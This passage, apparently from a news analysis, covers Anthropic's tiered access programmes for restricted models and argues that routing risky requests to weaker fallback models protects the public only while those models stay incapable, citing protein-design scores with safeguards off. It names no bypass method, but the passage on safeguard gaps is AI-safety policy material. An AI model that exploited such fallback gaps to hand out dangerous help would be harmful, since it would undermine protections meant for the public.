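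Anthropic had moved in the same direction in October, when it reorganised the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. By mid-November both programmes were taking applications for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest restricted model. Fable 5.2, the public version, still had safeguards that blocked or limited its help in risky areas.

Meanwhile, the fallback arrangement had become more complicated because the weaker models were catching up. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 82.6% on a protein-design test for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users only two months earlier. Sending a dangerous request to a weaker model protects the public only while that model can't help much either. Once it can, it needs strict classifiers of its own, and the people it was meant to serve run into false positives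 there too.
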